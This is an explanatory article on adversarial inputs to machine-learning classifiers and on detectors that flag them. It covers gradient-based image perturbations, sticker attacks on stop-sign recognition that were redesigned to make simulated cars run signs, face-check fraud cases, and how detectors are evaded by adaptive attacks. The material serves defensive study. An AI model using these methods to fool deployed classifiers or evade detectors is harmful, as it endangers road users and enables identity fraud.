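# Warnings that a classifier's input is probably adversarial: why they are needed and how to act on them

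## Adversarial inputs and the systems that act on a classifier's output

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input may be a photograph, a sound recording or a program file, and the classes may be the ten digits, or just "malicious" and "harmless". Engineers usually build classifiers by machine learning. They collect many examples labelled with the right class, adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels, and then run it on unlabelled inputs. The program, machine or procedure that acts on the classifier's answer is called the downstream system. In many deployments it acts before any person reads the answer, for example by unlocking a door or keeping a car at its current speed.

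An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately made or altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes, traces the idea to work from 1988, followed by demonstrations against spam filters in 2004. It credits two research groups with independently finding, in 2013, an effective way to produce such inputs for neural networks.

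Much of the later research uses the term more narrowly. In that research, the attacker takes an input that the classifier handles correctly and changes it too little for a person to notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected to this narrow definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They define an input as adversarial if an adversary supplied it to cause a mistake, whatever the input itself is like. The wider definition suits anyone running a real system, since a fraudster who uses a rubber mask is as much of a problem as one who uses a carefully computed pattern of pixels.

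### A small change to a photograph

The standard example is nonetheless of the narrow kind. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each colour value in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person (the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints them with these figures).

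Their recipe runs training backwards, in a sense. Training uses a cost, J, which measures how badly the model's answer y fits the input x, and it adjusts the model's parameters θ to bring that cost down. The attack leaves θ alone and adjusts x to push the cost up:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

For every value in the image, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves up or down by the same small amount ε.

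Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes are enough with a model that only multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If every value shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With ε at 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01 (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), the total rises by about 10.5, a large change for a score that decides between classes. Random noise changes the total much less because its increases and decreases mostly cancel. Although the attack works regardless of the cause, other researchers dispute this explanation, arguing that the model's response to the unaltered picture also grows with n.

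The quantity ε also serves as a perturbation budget, which is the largest change to an input that a defence claims to cover, measured by a stated distance. Here the distance is the biggest change to any single value. Other distances count how many pixels differ, or measure the overall size of the change. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept most of its experiments to changes of at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, since people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they see them at all. Attackers don't have to stay within the budget. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. He can crop the picture or film a television screen, and his viewers will put up with it.

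The formula above uses the model's gradient, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals. This makes it a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the system fully. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. Hiding the model's internals protects it less than one might expect, since recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 attempts, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and try the result on the real target, because inputs that fool one model often fool another. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and defences that look good against weaker attacks have often failed against adaptive ones.

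The attacker also doesn't always need access to the digital file. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the printouts with a phone under normal indoor lighting, and fed the photographs to the classifier. It still got a large fraction of them wrong, although nobody had designed the changes to survive printing.

### Why the wrong answer looks like any other

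The classifier's output may not reveal that the input was manipulated, because the classifier assigns every input to some class. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes the usual rule, in which the model computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. This rule divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one per class, with no overlaps or gaps. For example, a digit classifier that receives a picture of a shoe will return a digit.

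The confidence score does not make up for this. Most neural classifiers turn their raw scores into numbers that add up to 100%, and people tend to read the largest as the probability that the answer is right. But the calculation only compares the classes with each other. With two classes, a lead of 4 points in the raw scores gives 98% confidence, whatever produced the lead. An attack that raises the wrong class's score therefore also raises the confidence in that class.

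When Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits, one neural network got 89.4% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They then trained a network of the same kind on altered digits as well, so that it would resist the attack. Its error rate on such digits fell to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the ones it still got wrong was 81.4%. These are small models from 2014, and the exact percentages don't carry over to current systems, but the mechanism does. The attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which Miller and colleagues review, also lets the attacker set how confident the wrong answer should be. If an attacker knows that a system trusts everything above 95%, he can aim for a confidence above that threshold.

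### Attacks, ordinary mistakes and unfamiliar inputs

Classifiers also fail when nobody is attacking them. An ordinary mistake is a wrong answer on an input of the expected kind, such as a badly written 7 that the model mistakes for a 1. An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input comes from outside the conditions that the training data covered, such as an image from a scanner model that the hospital bought after the classifier was trained. Some unfamiliar inputs, like the shoe, belong to none of the classes. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* distinguishes these "rubbish class" inputs, which can also get a confident label, from real examples that somebody has modified.

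The categories overlap, which matters for any warning. An altered photograph may well be statistically unfamiliar, since natural photographs rarely contain the patterns that the alteration adds. A wig is an everyday object, but a man who wears one to fool a face recognition system is still attacking it. An attack differs from the other cases in somebody's intention, which no component that examines the input can observe directly, so it has to infer an attack from traces.

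Vassilev and colleagues report that a commercial detector of phishing pages (imitation websites that steal passwords) passed inputs it was uncertain about to security analysts, and that researchers who went through 4,600 of these identified 100, about 2%, as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing subtle changes to them.

Attacks need separate treatment because the attacker chooses the error. Test accuracy is an average over inputs that nobody picked to fool the classifier, and it describes the risk only if future inputs arrive in the same way. A low error rate on ordinary inputs doesn't show how often a model will fail under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a very simple model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong, but 99% of digits that had been altered to fool it, which people could still read easily.

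The attacker may also care which wrong answer comes out. In an untargeted attack any error will do, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular class. Without an attacker, image classifiers tend to confuse similar things, such as two breeds of sled dog. Kurakin and colleagues aimed for the class that the model rated least likely for each picture, so that a dog might be labelled as an aeroplane. An attacker who finds an input that works can reuse it, because most deployed classifiers give the same answer to the same input every time. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, concluded that security needs goals beyond accuracy. Of two models with the same number of errors, he would prefer the one that is less confident when wrong, does not repeat the same mistake on the same input, and makes mistakes that are worth less to an attacker.

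### Five deployments

How much a mistake is worth depends on what happens next. Five kinds of deployment will serve as examples.

| Deployment | The classifier's output | What acts on it | Harm from a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign recognition | The type of sign, such as "stop" | Driving software, or a display for the driver | The car crosses a junction without stopping, or brakes for no reason |
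| Mammogram reading | "Suspicious" or "not suspicious", often with a score | A radiologist, or software that orders the reading queue | A missed or delayed cancer diagnosis, or a needless biopsy |
| Face-based access | A match with an enrolled person, or none | A door lock, a login or a payment system | An impostor gets in, or the rightful user stays locked out |
| Malware filtering | "Malicious" or "harmless" | Software that blocks the file or lets it run | Malicious code runs, or a needed program disappears |
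| Content moderation | "Allowed", or a type of banned material | Software that publishes, hides or refers the post | Abusive material spreads, or a lawful post vanishes |

The evidence that people attack these systems is uneven, and it is strongest for face-based access. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an identity service that several US states used to check claims for unemployment benefit, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification in the second half of 2020, some with masks and some with deepfakes or pictures of other people. According to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

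Content moderation has real attackers too. Besides the pirate streams, Gilmer and colleagues describe a person who wants to get compromising images of someone past social media filters. This attacker can change the images a good deal, but the victim must remain recognisable or the harassment fails. Malware authors face a similar constraint because the altered file must still do its damage. For malware filters and road signs, researchers carried out the attacks that Vassilev and colleagues list. One team found a universal way to evade the malware detector of the security company Cylance, and another fooled a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs.

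A mammogram is harder to tamper with, because an attacker cannot use a sticker and would probably need access to the hospital's systems or the connection between scanner and classifier. Miller and colleagues point out that standard encryption would defeat an attacker who intercepts an input on its way to the classifier, and that the attacker may not know the input's true class. For example, someone who wanted to turn a "suspicious" mammogram into a "not suspicious" one would first have to know that it was suspicious.

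### Detectors, flags and fallbacks

If the classifier's own output carries no warning, something else has to supply one. A detector judges whether an input is likely to be adversarial, and its warning about an input is called a flag. The system may respond with rejection, which means that it withholds the class label and returns "no answer". Miller and colleagues call this option essential for authentication. Most people are not enrolled in any given face recognition system, so a system that must always pick the nearest enrolled person will eventually let a stranger in.

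When an input is rejected, the downstream system still has to do something without the classifier's output. That action is called the fallback. A locked door has a simple fallback, which is to stay shut while a guard comes over, but a car that is already moving has no equally obvious one.

*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), by Metzen, Genewein and colleagues at Bosch, made an early case for this arrangement. At the time, most work on defences tried to make the classifier itself give the right answer under attack, for instance by training it on adversarial inputs. The Bosch group instead attached a small second network, the detector, to an image classifier. The detector took in the classifier's intermediate values and produced a number between 0 and 1, which the group read as the probability that the input was adversarial. To train it, they froze the classifier, made an adversarial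 copy of every training image, and taught the detector to tell originals from copies.

They acknowledged that this does not recover the right label, but argued that it lets the system turn to a fallback. A face recognition system that suspects an attack could ask a person to check the identity. A partly autonomous machine could switch off autonomous operation and call for human help, "along with a warning that someone might be manipulating the system".

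The argument is attractive because the detector does not have to identify what the image shows. But the argument assumes that a person is available and can classify the image better than the machine, which is plausible at a border gate and much less so for a filter that handles millions of files a day. It also assumes that the detector flags inputs when it should. Metzen and colleagues reported that their own detector, when trained only on ordinary attacks, could do little better than chance against an attacker who knew the detector and tried to fool it and the classifier at once.

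## How a manipulated classification affects later decisions

The value of a warning depends on what the wrong label would do if nobody caught it. In some systems it would have no effect, because a later stage corrects or ignores it. Other systems store the label and keep acting on it after the manipulated input is gone, or turn a small error into a completely different plan. An attack has component-level success when it makes the classifier err, and system-level success when it makes the whole system take a harmful action. Most of the evidence comes from driving, where researchers have compared the two most carefully.

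### One missed stop sign, stage by stage

A car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, and its camera takes 20 images a second. A model finds and labels the objects in each image. Engineers call this model an object detector, but we call it a recogniser here to distinguish it from a detector of adversarial inputs. Suppose stickers on the sign make the recogniser miss it in one image. In effect, the recogniser has wrongly labelled the sign "nothing there".

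That answer goes first to a tracker, which links what the recogniser finds across successive images. Recognisers can miss objects even without an attack, for instance when a lorry drives past or the sun hits the lens, and a tracker compensates for such misses. A typical tracker opens a record for an object only after the recogniser has found it in H images in a row, and deletes the record only after R misses in a row. According to *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, uses H = 4 and R = 6, so a single miss does not delete a record.

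The planner uses the tracker's records to plan what the car should do over the next few seconds, in this case stop at the line, and the controller applies the brakes. From 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, so the tracker must have the sign on record while the car is still at least that far away. An attacker therefore has to make the recogniser miss the sign repeatedly on the stretch of road before that point. A false sign also requires repeated errors, because the recogniser must report it four times in a row before the tracker opens a record.

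### Five attacks and no violations

Wang and colleagues studied this chain. They chose the most effective published attacks on four widely used recognisers, which gave five pairings of attack and recogniser, and printed the altered stop signs at full size. They then filmed each sign at the roadside with a phone, from 45 metres down to 4, and counted how often the recogniser found it in each of nine distance bands. In a driving simulator, they deleted the sign from the recogniser's output at the miss rates measured at the roadside, and let software of the kind used in real cars handle the tracking, planning and braking. They ran each pairing ten times at each of three speeds, 25, 30 and 35 mph.

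The attacks made the recognisers miss the sign between 5.2% and 71.2% of the time, averaged over the distance bands. None of the attacks made the car cross a stop line at any speed where it stopped properly for an ordinary sign.

The tracker compensated for the misses because they were concentrated far from the sign. In one pairing, the recogniser missed the altered sign in most images taken from beyond 20 metres, but still found it in 90.4% of those taken from between 15 and 20 metres. With Apollo's settings, the tracker drops its record of a sign only after six consecutive misses. If each image independently has a 9.6% chance of a miss, the chance of missing the sign in any particular six images is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million.

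The highest miss rate also overstates the attack's effect. It was recorded with YOLOv2, an old recogniser that never found even an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres. Five of the nine distance bands therefore counted as almost complete successes for the attack, although the stickers made no difference there. Between 5 and 20 metres, the critical range for this recogniser, it missed the altered sign 33.1% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the ordinary sign (an average of the published rates).

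The group then redesigned the attacks to account for the whole car. To make a pattern work from many distances, an attacker optimises it over views of the sign at different sizes. Earlier attackers had drawn those sizes evenly from a range they chose with little justification. But when a car approaches a sign at constant speed, most images show the sign small and distant. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with width s = fL/D, where f is the camera's focal length, so the number of images that show the sign at size s falls off as 1/s². The redesigned attacks used this distribution and concentrated on the distances between the point where the recogniser first finds the sign and the point where the car has to brake.

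Changing both the sizes and the distances raised violations from none to about 70% of runs on average. Changing only the sizes raised them to about 20%, and changing only the distances to about 28%. This rise could not have been predicted from how often the detector missed the sign. The original attack on YOLOv2 caused misses 71.2% of the time but no violations. The redesigned attack on the newer YOLOv5 caused misses only 62.3% of the time, but the car ran the sign in 80% of runs at 30 mph and in every run at 35 mph. At 25 mph, where the car can brake later, the attack needed a further adjustment to cause violations in 10% of runs.

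The original attacks' failure also depended on hard braking. A car that slows by 6.0 metres per second every second needs about 20 metres to stop from 35 mph (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). If it slows by only 3.4, it needs about 36 metres, so it must recognise the sign from farther away, where these attacks work better. In a separate test at 35 mph, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations with hard braking. With gentle braking, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, an open-source alternative.

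Tracking does not protect against every attack either. The group also tested a printed T-shirt that hides a pedestrian from the recogniser. The original shirt led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned one in about 82%. The researchers did not compare either shirt with an ordinary one, so some of these collisions may have had another cause.

The simulation probably makes the tracker look better than it is, because it dropped each sighting of the sign at random. On a real road, consecutive images look much alike, so a miss in one makes a miss in the next more likely, and long runs of misses should be more common than in the simulation.

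### Cars that remember signs

Several of the same researchers tested whether the attacks also work on cars that people can buy (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and drove them past altered signs on the roof of a parking structure. Because they had no access to the cars' software, they computed the alterations against public models and relied on them working on the cars too. They tested all 30 combinations of three attack methods, two public models and five sign-reading functions (two cars read stop signs, three read speed limits, and one of them does both), running each three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

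The attack had no effect in any run for 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, one car's stop-sign function failed every time, but its speed-limit function was unaffected. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for research models in the original papers. The published rates also did not predict well which attack would work. One of the two successful methods had carried over to other models only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, while the method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

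Three runs give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. At 95% confidence, an attack that works in all three runs could have a true success rate as low as about 37%, and one that fails in all three could still work up to 63% of the time.

To find out why the success rate was low, the team parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored. Ordinary tracking drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars keep the sign's type and position until they pass its location, however long that takes.

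This memory protects against attacks that hide a sign and helps attacks that create a false one. To hide a sign, the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could otherwise notice the sign and store it. A false sign only has to succeed once. If the attack succeeds with probability x at each of m independent moments, then

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = x^m \qquad P(\text{false sign gets stored}) = 1-(1-x)^m$$

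If the component-level success rate is x = 0.7 for both attacks and m = 10, hiding succeeds with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, while the false sign succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3¹⁰, which is more than 99.99%.

Independence is a strong assumption. If an attack that works at one moment works at all of them, both probabilities stay at 70%. Real cases probably lie between independence and this perfect correlation. The results on the cars are closer to perfect correlation, since each attack worked in all three runs or in none.

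Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of these formulas, in which the success rate varies with distance, to published attacks. Judged image by image, one team's hiding attack looked about three times as effective as its false-sign attack. But when the calculation included memory, the false-sign attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the real cars, so the claim that memory makes false-sign attacks more effective is based on calculation.

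Memory also doesn't explain which car failed. The car with the vulnerable stop-sign function is one of the three that remember signs, and the car without this memory resisted all six attacks tried on it. Memory may well make hiding attacks less successful in general, as the researchers suggest, but these results must have another cause.

The rooftop tests may also make hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road, because the cars drove at only 5 mph, the limit on the roof. A car takes over 20 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph. If the car has one chance per second to store the sign and x = 0.7, the simple formula puts a hiding attack's chance of success at less than 0.1% at 5 mph and about 34% at 35 mph.

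An attack can also make the classifier mistake one sign for another, for example a limit of 25 for a limit of 45. If the car keeps its first reading, the attacker has to fool the classifier from far away. If later readings replace earlier ones, the last reading before the car passes the sign decides which limit applies.

If a warning comes after a car has stored a false sign, discarding the current image no longer helps. The warning is then useful only if the system can trace the stored entry and delete it.

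### Small errors and smooth wrong plans

A tracker reduces the effect of small errors, but some newer planners can amplify them. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) describes planners that hold a fixed list of possible paths, sometimes thousands of them. A learned model scores every path from the camera images, and the car follows the one with the highest score, just as a digit classifier picks the highest-scoring digit. Suppose that staying behind a lorry scores 0.51 and pulling out scores 0.49. If the first score drops and the second rises by slightly more than 0.01 each, the car pulls out, with no intermediate result such as pulling out a little. In simulation, small changes to the camera image were enough to switch the choice from a safe path to an unsafe one. None of the planners the paper examines checks a path for safety after choosing it.

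A check that rejects any movement that a car can't make, or that would throw the passengers about, would probably still let some wrong paths through. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three kinds of model predict the path of a test car at three crossings in Ingolstadt, Germany. Without an attack, the predicted end point was on average less than 10 centimetres from where the car really went. The stronger of two attacks raised that error to between 5 and 8 metres. The attacked paths were often "kinematically smooth while being semantically incorrect", meaning that they curved like a real car's path but left the lane or overshot the exit of a turn. To catch such a path, a check would have to compare it with the lanes and the rules of the crossing.

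The experiment has limits. The attack came after the camera stage and changed the 97 numbers that describe the car and its surroundings, so an attacker would already need access deep inside the system. The predictions never steered the car, so the experiment could not show whether the car would have recovered a moment later. The researchers based their remark about smoothness on looking at the worst failures and did not run a plausibility check on them.

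### Driving under continuous and occasional attack

When the software does steer, every action changes what the camera sees next, and errors can build up. Engineers call this closed-loop driving. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested it in a simulator with two research systems, Transfuser and Interfuser. Both are end-to-end systems, which turn sensor readings into driving commands without separately built stages for recognition, tracking and planning. Interfuser adds a safety controller that restricts what the car may do.

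The researchers disturbed only the camera images. One attack blurred them, as sound waves can when they shake the camera's stabiliser. Another added faint patterns that made the software detect objects that weren't there. The third imitated electromagnetic interference, which leaves coloured strips across the picture. The researchers applied each attack to every image, every fourth image or every eleventh image. The camera produced 20 images a second, so attacking every eleventh image disturbed about two per second.

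The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a factor for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. Blurring gave these scores:

| Images blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.24 |
| Every eleventh | 36 | 70 |
| Every fourth | 18 | 26.13 |
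| Every image | 0.13 | 1.47 |

Transfuser's score of 36 on a completed route is consistent with two collisions with other vehicles, since each collision multiplies the score by 0.6 (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). Two blurred images a second were apparently enough to cause this, although most of the images in between were clean.

Results for the other two attacks were less consistent. Under interference, Interfuser scored a perfect 100 in three of nine settings, compared with 74.24 without any attack. The score without an attack was low because the safety controller made the car drive slowly and stop needlessly, so it ran out of time. Transfuser scored 23.4 when false objects appeared in every image, but only 1.1 when they appeared in every fourth. All the results come from one 1,130-metre route, and many scores are exact products of the penalty factors, which suggests a single run per setting. The collapse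 under continuous blur is too large to attribute to chance. The other results are evidence that occasional disturbances can cause accidents, but they give little indication of how often.

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector for these attacks. It compares the overlapping views of three cameras with each other and with the previous moment, because an attack tends to make them inconsistent. It then classifies each moment as ordinary or as one of the three attacks. It classified all 4,450 test cases correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds per case. An older detector, CyberDet, reached 98.1% accuracy with about twenty times as many parameters.

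The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the detector had trained on the same three attacks in the same simulator, though on a different route. A method that only looks for unusual images recognised the blur but did no better than chance on the false objects, which suggests that the training examples matter a great deal. The test also included only 1,780 ordinary cases. The detector flagged none of them, but its true false positive rate could still be about 0.17%, which would mean a false flag every 30 seconds at 20 images a second.

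The researchers didn't test an adaptive attack. They argue that an attacker would struggle to produce sound or radio signals precise enough to fool the detector as well, but this argument doesn't cover false objects added directly to the digital image. They also ran the detector only on recorded images and left the fallback controller to future work, so nobody has shown that its flags would have prevented any of the collisions.

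### A fraud that paid out

Outside driving, one well-documented loss involves the New Jersey man with the wigs. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California, in *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*. He used names, birth dates and Social Security numbers that he had collected on the dark web. The state's employment department relied on ID.me to verify claimants before processing their claims. The department approved dozens of his claims and had a bank mail debit cards to addresses he controlled, and he withdrew the money at cash machines. The actual losses were at least $3.4 million, more than earlier accounts had reported.

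The wig, the fake licences and the face check appear in press reports such as The Daily Beast's *Wig-Wearing Jersey Guy Scammed Facial-Recognition Company Used by Feds Out of $900K*, but not in the prosecutors' announcement. The man presented himself the same way in at least 78 claims, whatever the age or sex of the person he impersonated, according to court papers quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Zookeeper, Chauffeur Among 78 Phony IDs Used By Man In Benefits Scam*.

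The face matcher may have worked correctly. If it compared his live photograph with the one on the forged licence, both pictures showed the same man, and it was right to report a match. The harm came from treating that match as proof that he was the person named on the licence. In that case the attack had system-level success without component-level success against the face matcher, and a detector for manipulated face images would have found no manipulation. ID.me eventually identified him through an internal investigation. Comparing claims could have revealed the same face under dozens of names, although each claim may have looked normal by itself.

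In two Chinese cases, the losses were smaller but it is clearer that a face check failed. A man in Nanjing used face-swapping software to get past a financial platform's face check, entered 23 people's accounts and stole 15,996 yuan, a little over $2,000, according to OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025). A student in Changsha fooled payment platforms with generated videos of moving faces and helped steal more than 50,000 yuan, according to OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026). Software wrote both summaries, so the details deserve some caution.

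South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that a group in Shanghai used manipulated photographs to pass the face check of a government tax platform. This let the group's shell company issue false invoices totaling 500 million yuan. That figure is much larger than the previous one, but it is the amount written on the invoices, and the article doesn't say how much tax the state lost. The case still shows that a single wrong acceptance can have large effects later if it opens an account that stays open.

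### Where a warning is worth most

A warning is most useful when the system acts on the classifier's label automatically. If a face check unlocks a door without human review, nobody has a chance to object before it opens. A warning adds less when a moderation system already sends doubtful posts to a person, though it may still help that person know what to look for.

The harm also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. A moderator can restore a wrongly hidden post the next day, though its author suffers some harm in the meantime. Nobody can recall cash that a machine has dispensed, and a car that starts braking too late can't stop at the line. If a system stores a wrong classification, the error persists after the input that caused it is gone. For example, a malware filter that adds a malicious file to its list of harmless programs and never scans it again will let that file through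 every time.

A later check reduces the need for a warning only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the classifier. A tracker is a weak check because all its information comes from the recogniser. It handles scattered misses well but fails when the attacker can produce a long run of them. A map that lists stop signs would be more independent, as would a radiologist who reads the mammogram before seeing the software's score.

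When several of these features are present, the flag must also arrive before the harm becomes irreversible. A car at 30 mph that first recognises a stop sign from 30 metres away has about one second before it must brake. California's employment department could have acted on a flag at any time before the debit card went into the post.

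## How detectors decide that an input is suspect, and how far to trust them

Most detectors give each input a score for how suspicious it looks and flag the input if the score passes a threshold. Moving the threshold to catch more attacks also flags more ordinary inputs, so a claim about a detector needs two figures: the true positive rate, which is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. The true positive rate isn't enough on its own, because a detector that flags every input reaches 100% without distinguishing adversarial inputs from ordinary ones.

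### Unusual activity inside the classifier

A neural network works in layers, each computing new values from those of the layer before. The Bosch detector learned to recognise attacks from these intermediate values, called activations.

Another method can be built without examples of attacks. The defender runs the training images through the classifier and stores the activations of the last layer before the class scores. When the classifier labels a new image "dog", the detector compares the image's activations with those stored for the training images of dogs, and flags the image if the match is poor.

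Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested both methods. The Bosch detector caught about 99% of pictures altered by simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% of altered pictures and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary ones, although this attack was not designed to evade the detector. The comparison with stored activations worked on handwritten digits but failed on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. In 80% of cases, the altered picture matched the stored examples of the class it was mistaken for better than the original matched those of the correct class.

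A detector can also rely on a pattern that has little to do with attacks in general. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that altered digits show statistical patterns that ordinary digits almost never contain. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the blank border around each digit, where the pixels are zero in ordinary images but the attacks had changed them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no such border.

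### Answers that change too easily

Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *VisionGuard*, started from the observation that light compression rarely changes how a classifier labels an ordinary photograph, but often changes how it labels an altered one. Their detector, also called VisionGuard, works in four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the picture and record the probability it gives to each class.
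2. Compress the picture slightly, as a camera does when it saves a JPEG file.
3. Run the classifier on the compressed copy.
4. Measure how much the two lists of probabilities differ, and flag the picture if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two lists of probabilities g and g′:

$$D(g, g') = \sum_i g_i \ln\frac{g_i}{g'_i}$$

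VisionGuard computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the classifier's outputs for a picture and for its compressed copy, in both directions, and keeps the smaller result. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives a picture 95% and 5%. If it gives the compressed copy 93% and 7%, the divergence is about 0.003. If it gives the copy 40% and 60%, the divergence is about 0.7.

Kantaros and colleagues tested VisionGuard on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They measured its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial picture gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, which is 50% for guessing. VisionGuard's AUC was between 85.6% and 99.8%, depending on the attack, and it took 0.08 seconds per picture. The comparison with stored activations did no better than guessing on these photographs, and it needed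 36 hours of preparation and 4.8 gigabytes of storage. VisionGuard did less well on handwritten digits, where its AUC for one attack was only 57.1%.

In another test, VisionGuard could not distinguish ordinary pictures with added random noise from clean ones. This is good, since dust on a lens should not set off a warning.

The VisionGuard paper left attackers who know the method out of scope, but acknowledged that they could add VisionGuard's score to the constraints on the altered picture. To counter this, it proposed choosing the compression setting at random for each picture. In a preliminary test, the AUC fell by only 2 to 5% when the attacker had badly misjudged the score. Carlini and Wagner had earlier examined a similar defence that blurs each picture before classifying it. Blurring undid 80% of the attacks that ignored it, but once they included the blur in the attack's calculations,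 the attack succeeded without making larger changes to the picture.

### Disagreement between models, sensors or moments

A second classifier can check the first. In *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), the classifier picks a class and a second network, the verifier, gives its own probability for that class. The suspicion score is one minus this probability, so if the classifier picks "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" only 3%, the score is 0.97. This uses more information than checking whether the two networks pick the same class, because the score also reflects how weakly the verifier agrees when they do.

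An attack that fools one model often fools others, so a verifier trained in the ordinary way would add little. Vashagh and Razavi-Far start with a copy of the classifier and train it further on pictures altered to fool both the classifier and the verifier, training it to give each picture its original label. The resulting verifier is less accurate than the classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures (85.7% against 93.0%), which is acceptable because it only has to check the classifier's answer.

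Other detectors compare data from different sensors or times. The AD² detector, for example, compares overlapping camera views and successive images. To get past such a comparison, an attacker has to produce the same false picture in every view, which is difficult if they interfere with only one camera. But they can do it easily by putting a sticker on a sign. Every camera sees the same sticker, so agreement between cameras is weak evidence that the object is genuine.

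### Testing a batch instead of one input

The methods above judge each input separately, or together with what other sensors recorded at about the same time. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested instead whether a whole batch of inputs could have come from the same source as the training data. Their test searches for a function f whose average on one set is as far as possible above its average on the other:

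$$\text{difference} = \sup_{f} \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(y_j) \right)$$

Here the x's are n training inputs and the y's are the m inputs in the batch. The search covers only smooth functions, because an unrestricted function could separate any two sets. Grosse and colleagues resampled the data 10,000 times to estimate how large the difference gets by chance. They treated a batch as suspect if chance would produce a difference at least as large less than 5% of the time, so about one in 20 ordinary batches also looked suspect.

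Fifty altered inputs were usually enough for the test to succeed in all 200 repetitions, whether the data were handwritten digits, Android apps or blood-serum measurements from a breast cancer study. But one attack on digits required batches of 100, and another, which changed about one pixel per picture, went undetected even in batches of 500.

A positive result shows that an attack is probably under way, but not which inputs belong to it. An operator could use it to tighten other checks or start an investigation, but not to decide which file to block. Every suspect batch in these experiments consisted entirely of altered inputs. If only one input in ten were adversarial, the difference between the averages would shrink to a tenth, and the test would need roughly a hundred times as many inputs, because chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the batch size.

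The test also works only against crude attacks. Carlini and Wagner repeated it with a stronger attack that was not designed to evade it, and the test found nothing unusual in 100 altered digits or in 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 pictures. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged the problem in a footnote to their paper.

### Turning a small margin into a guarantee

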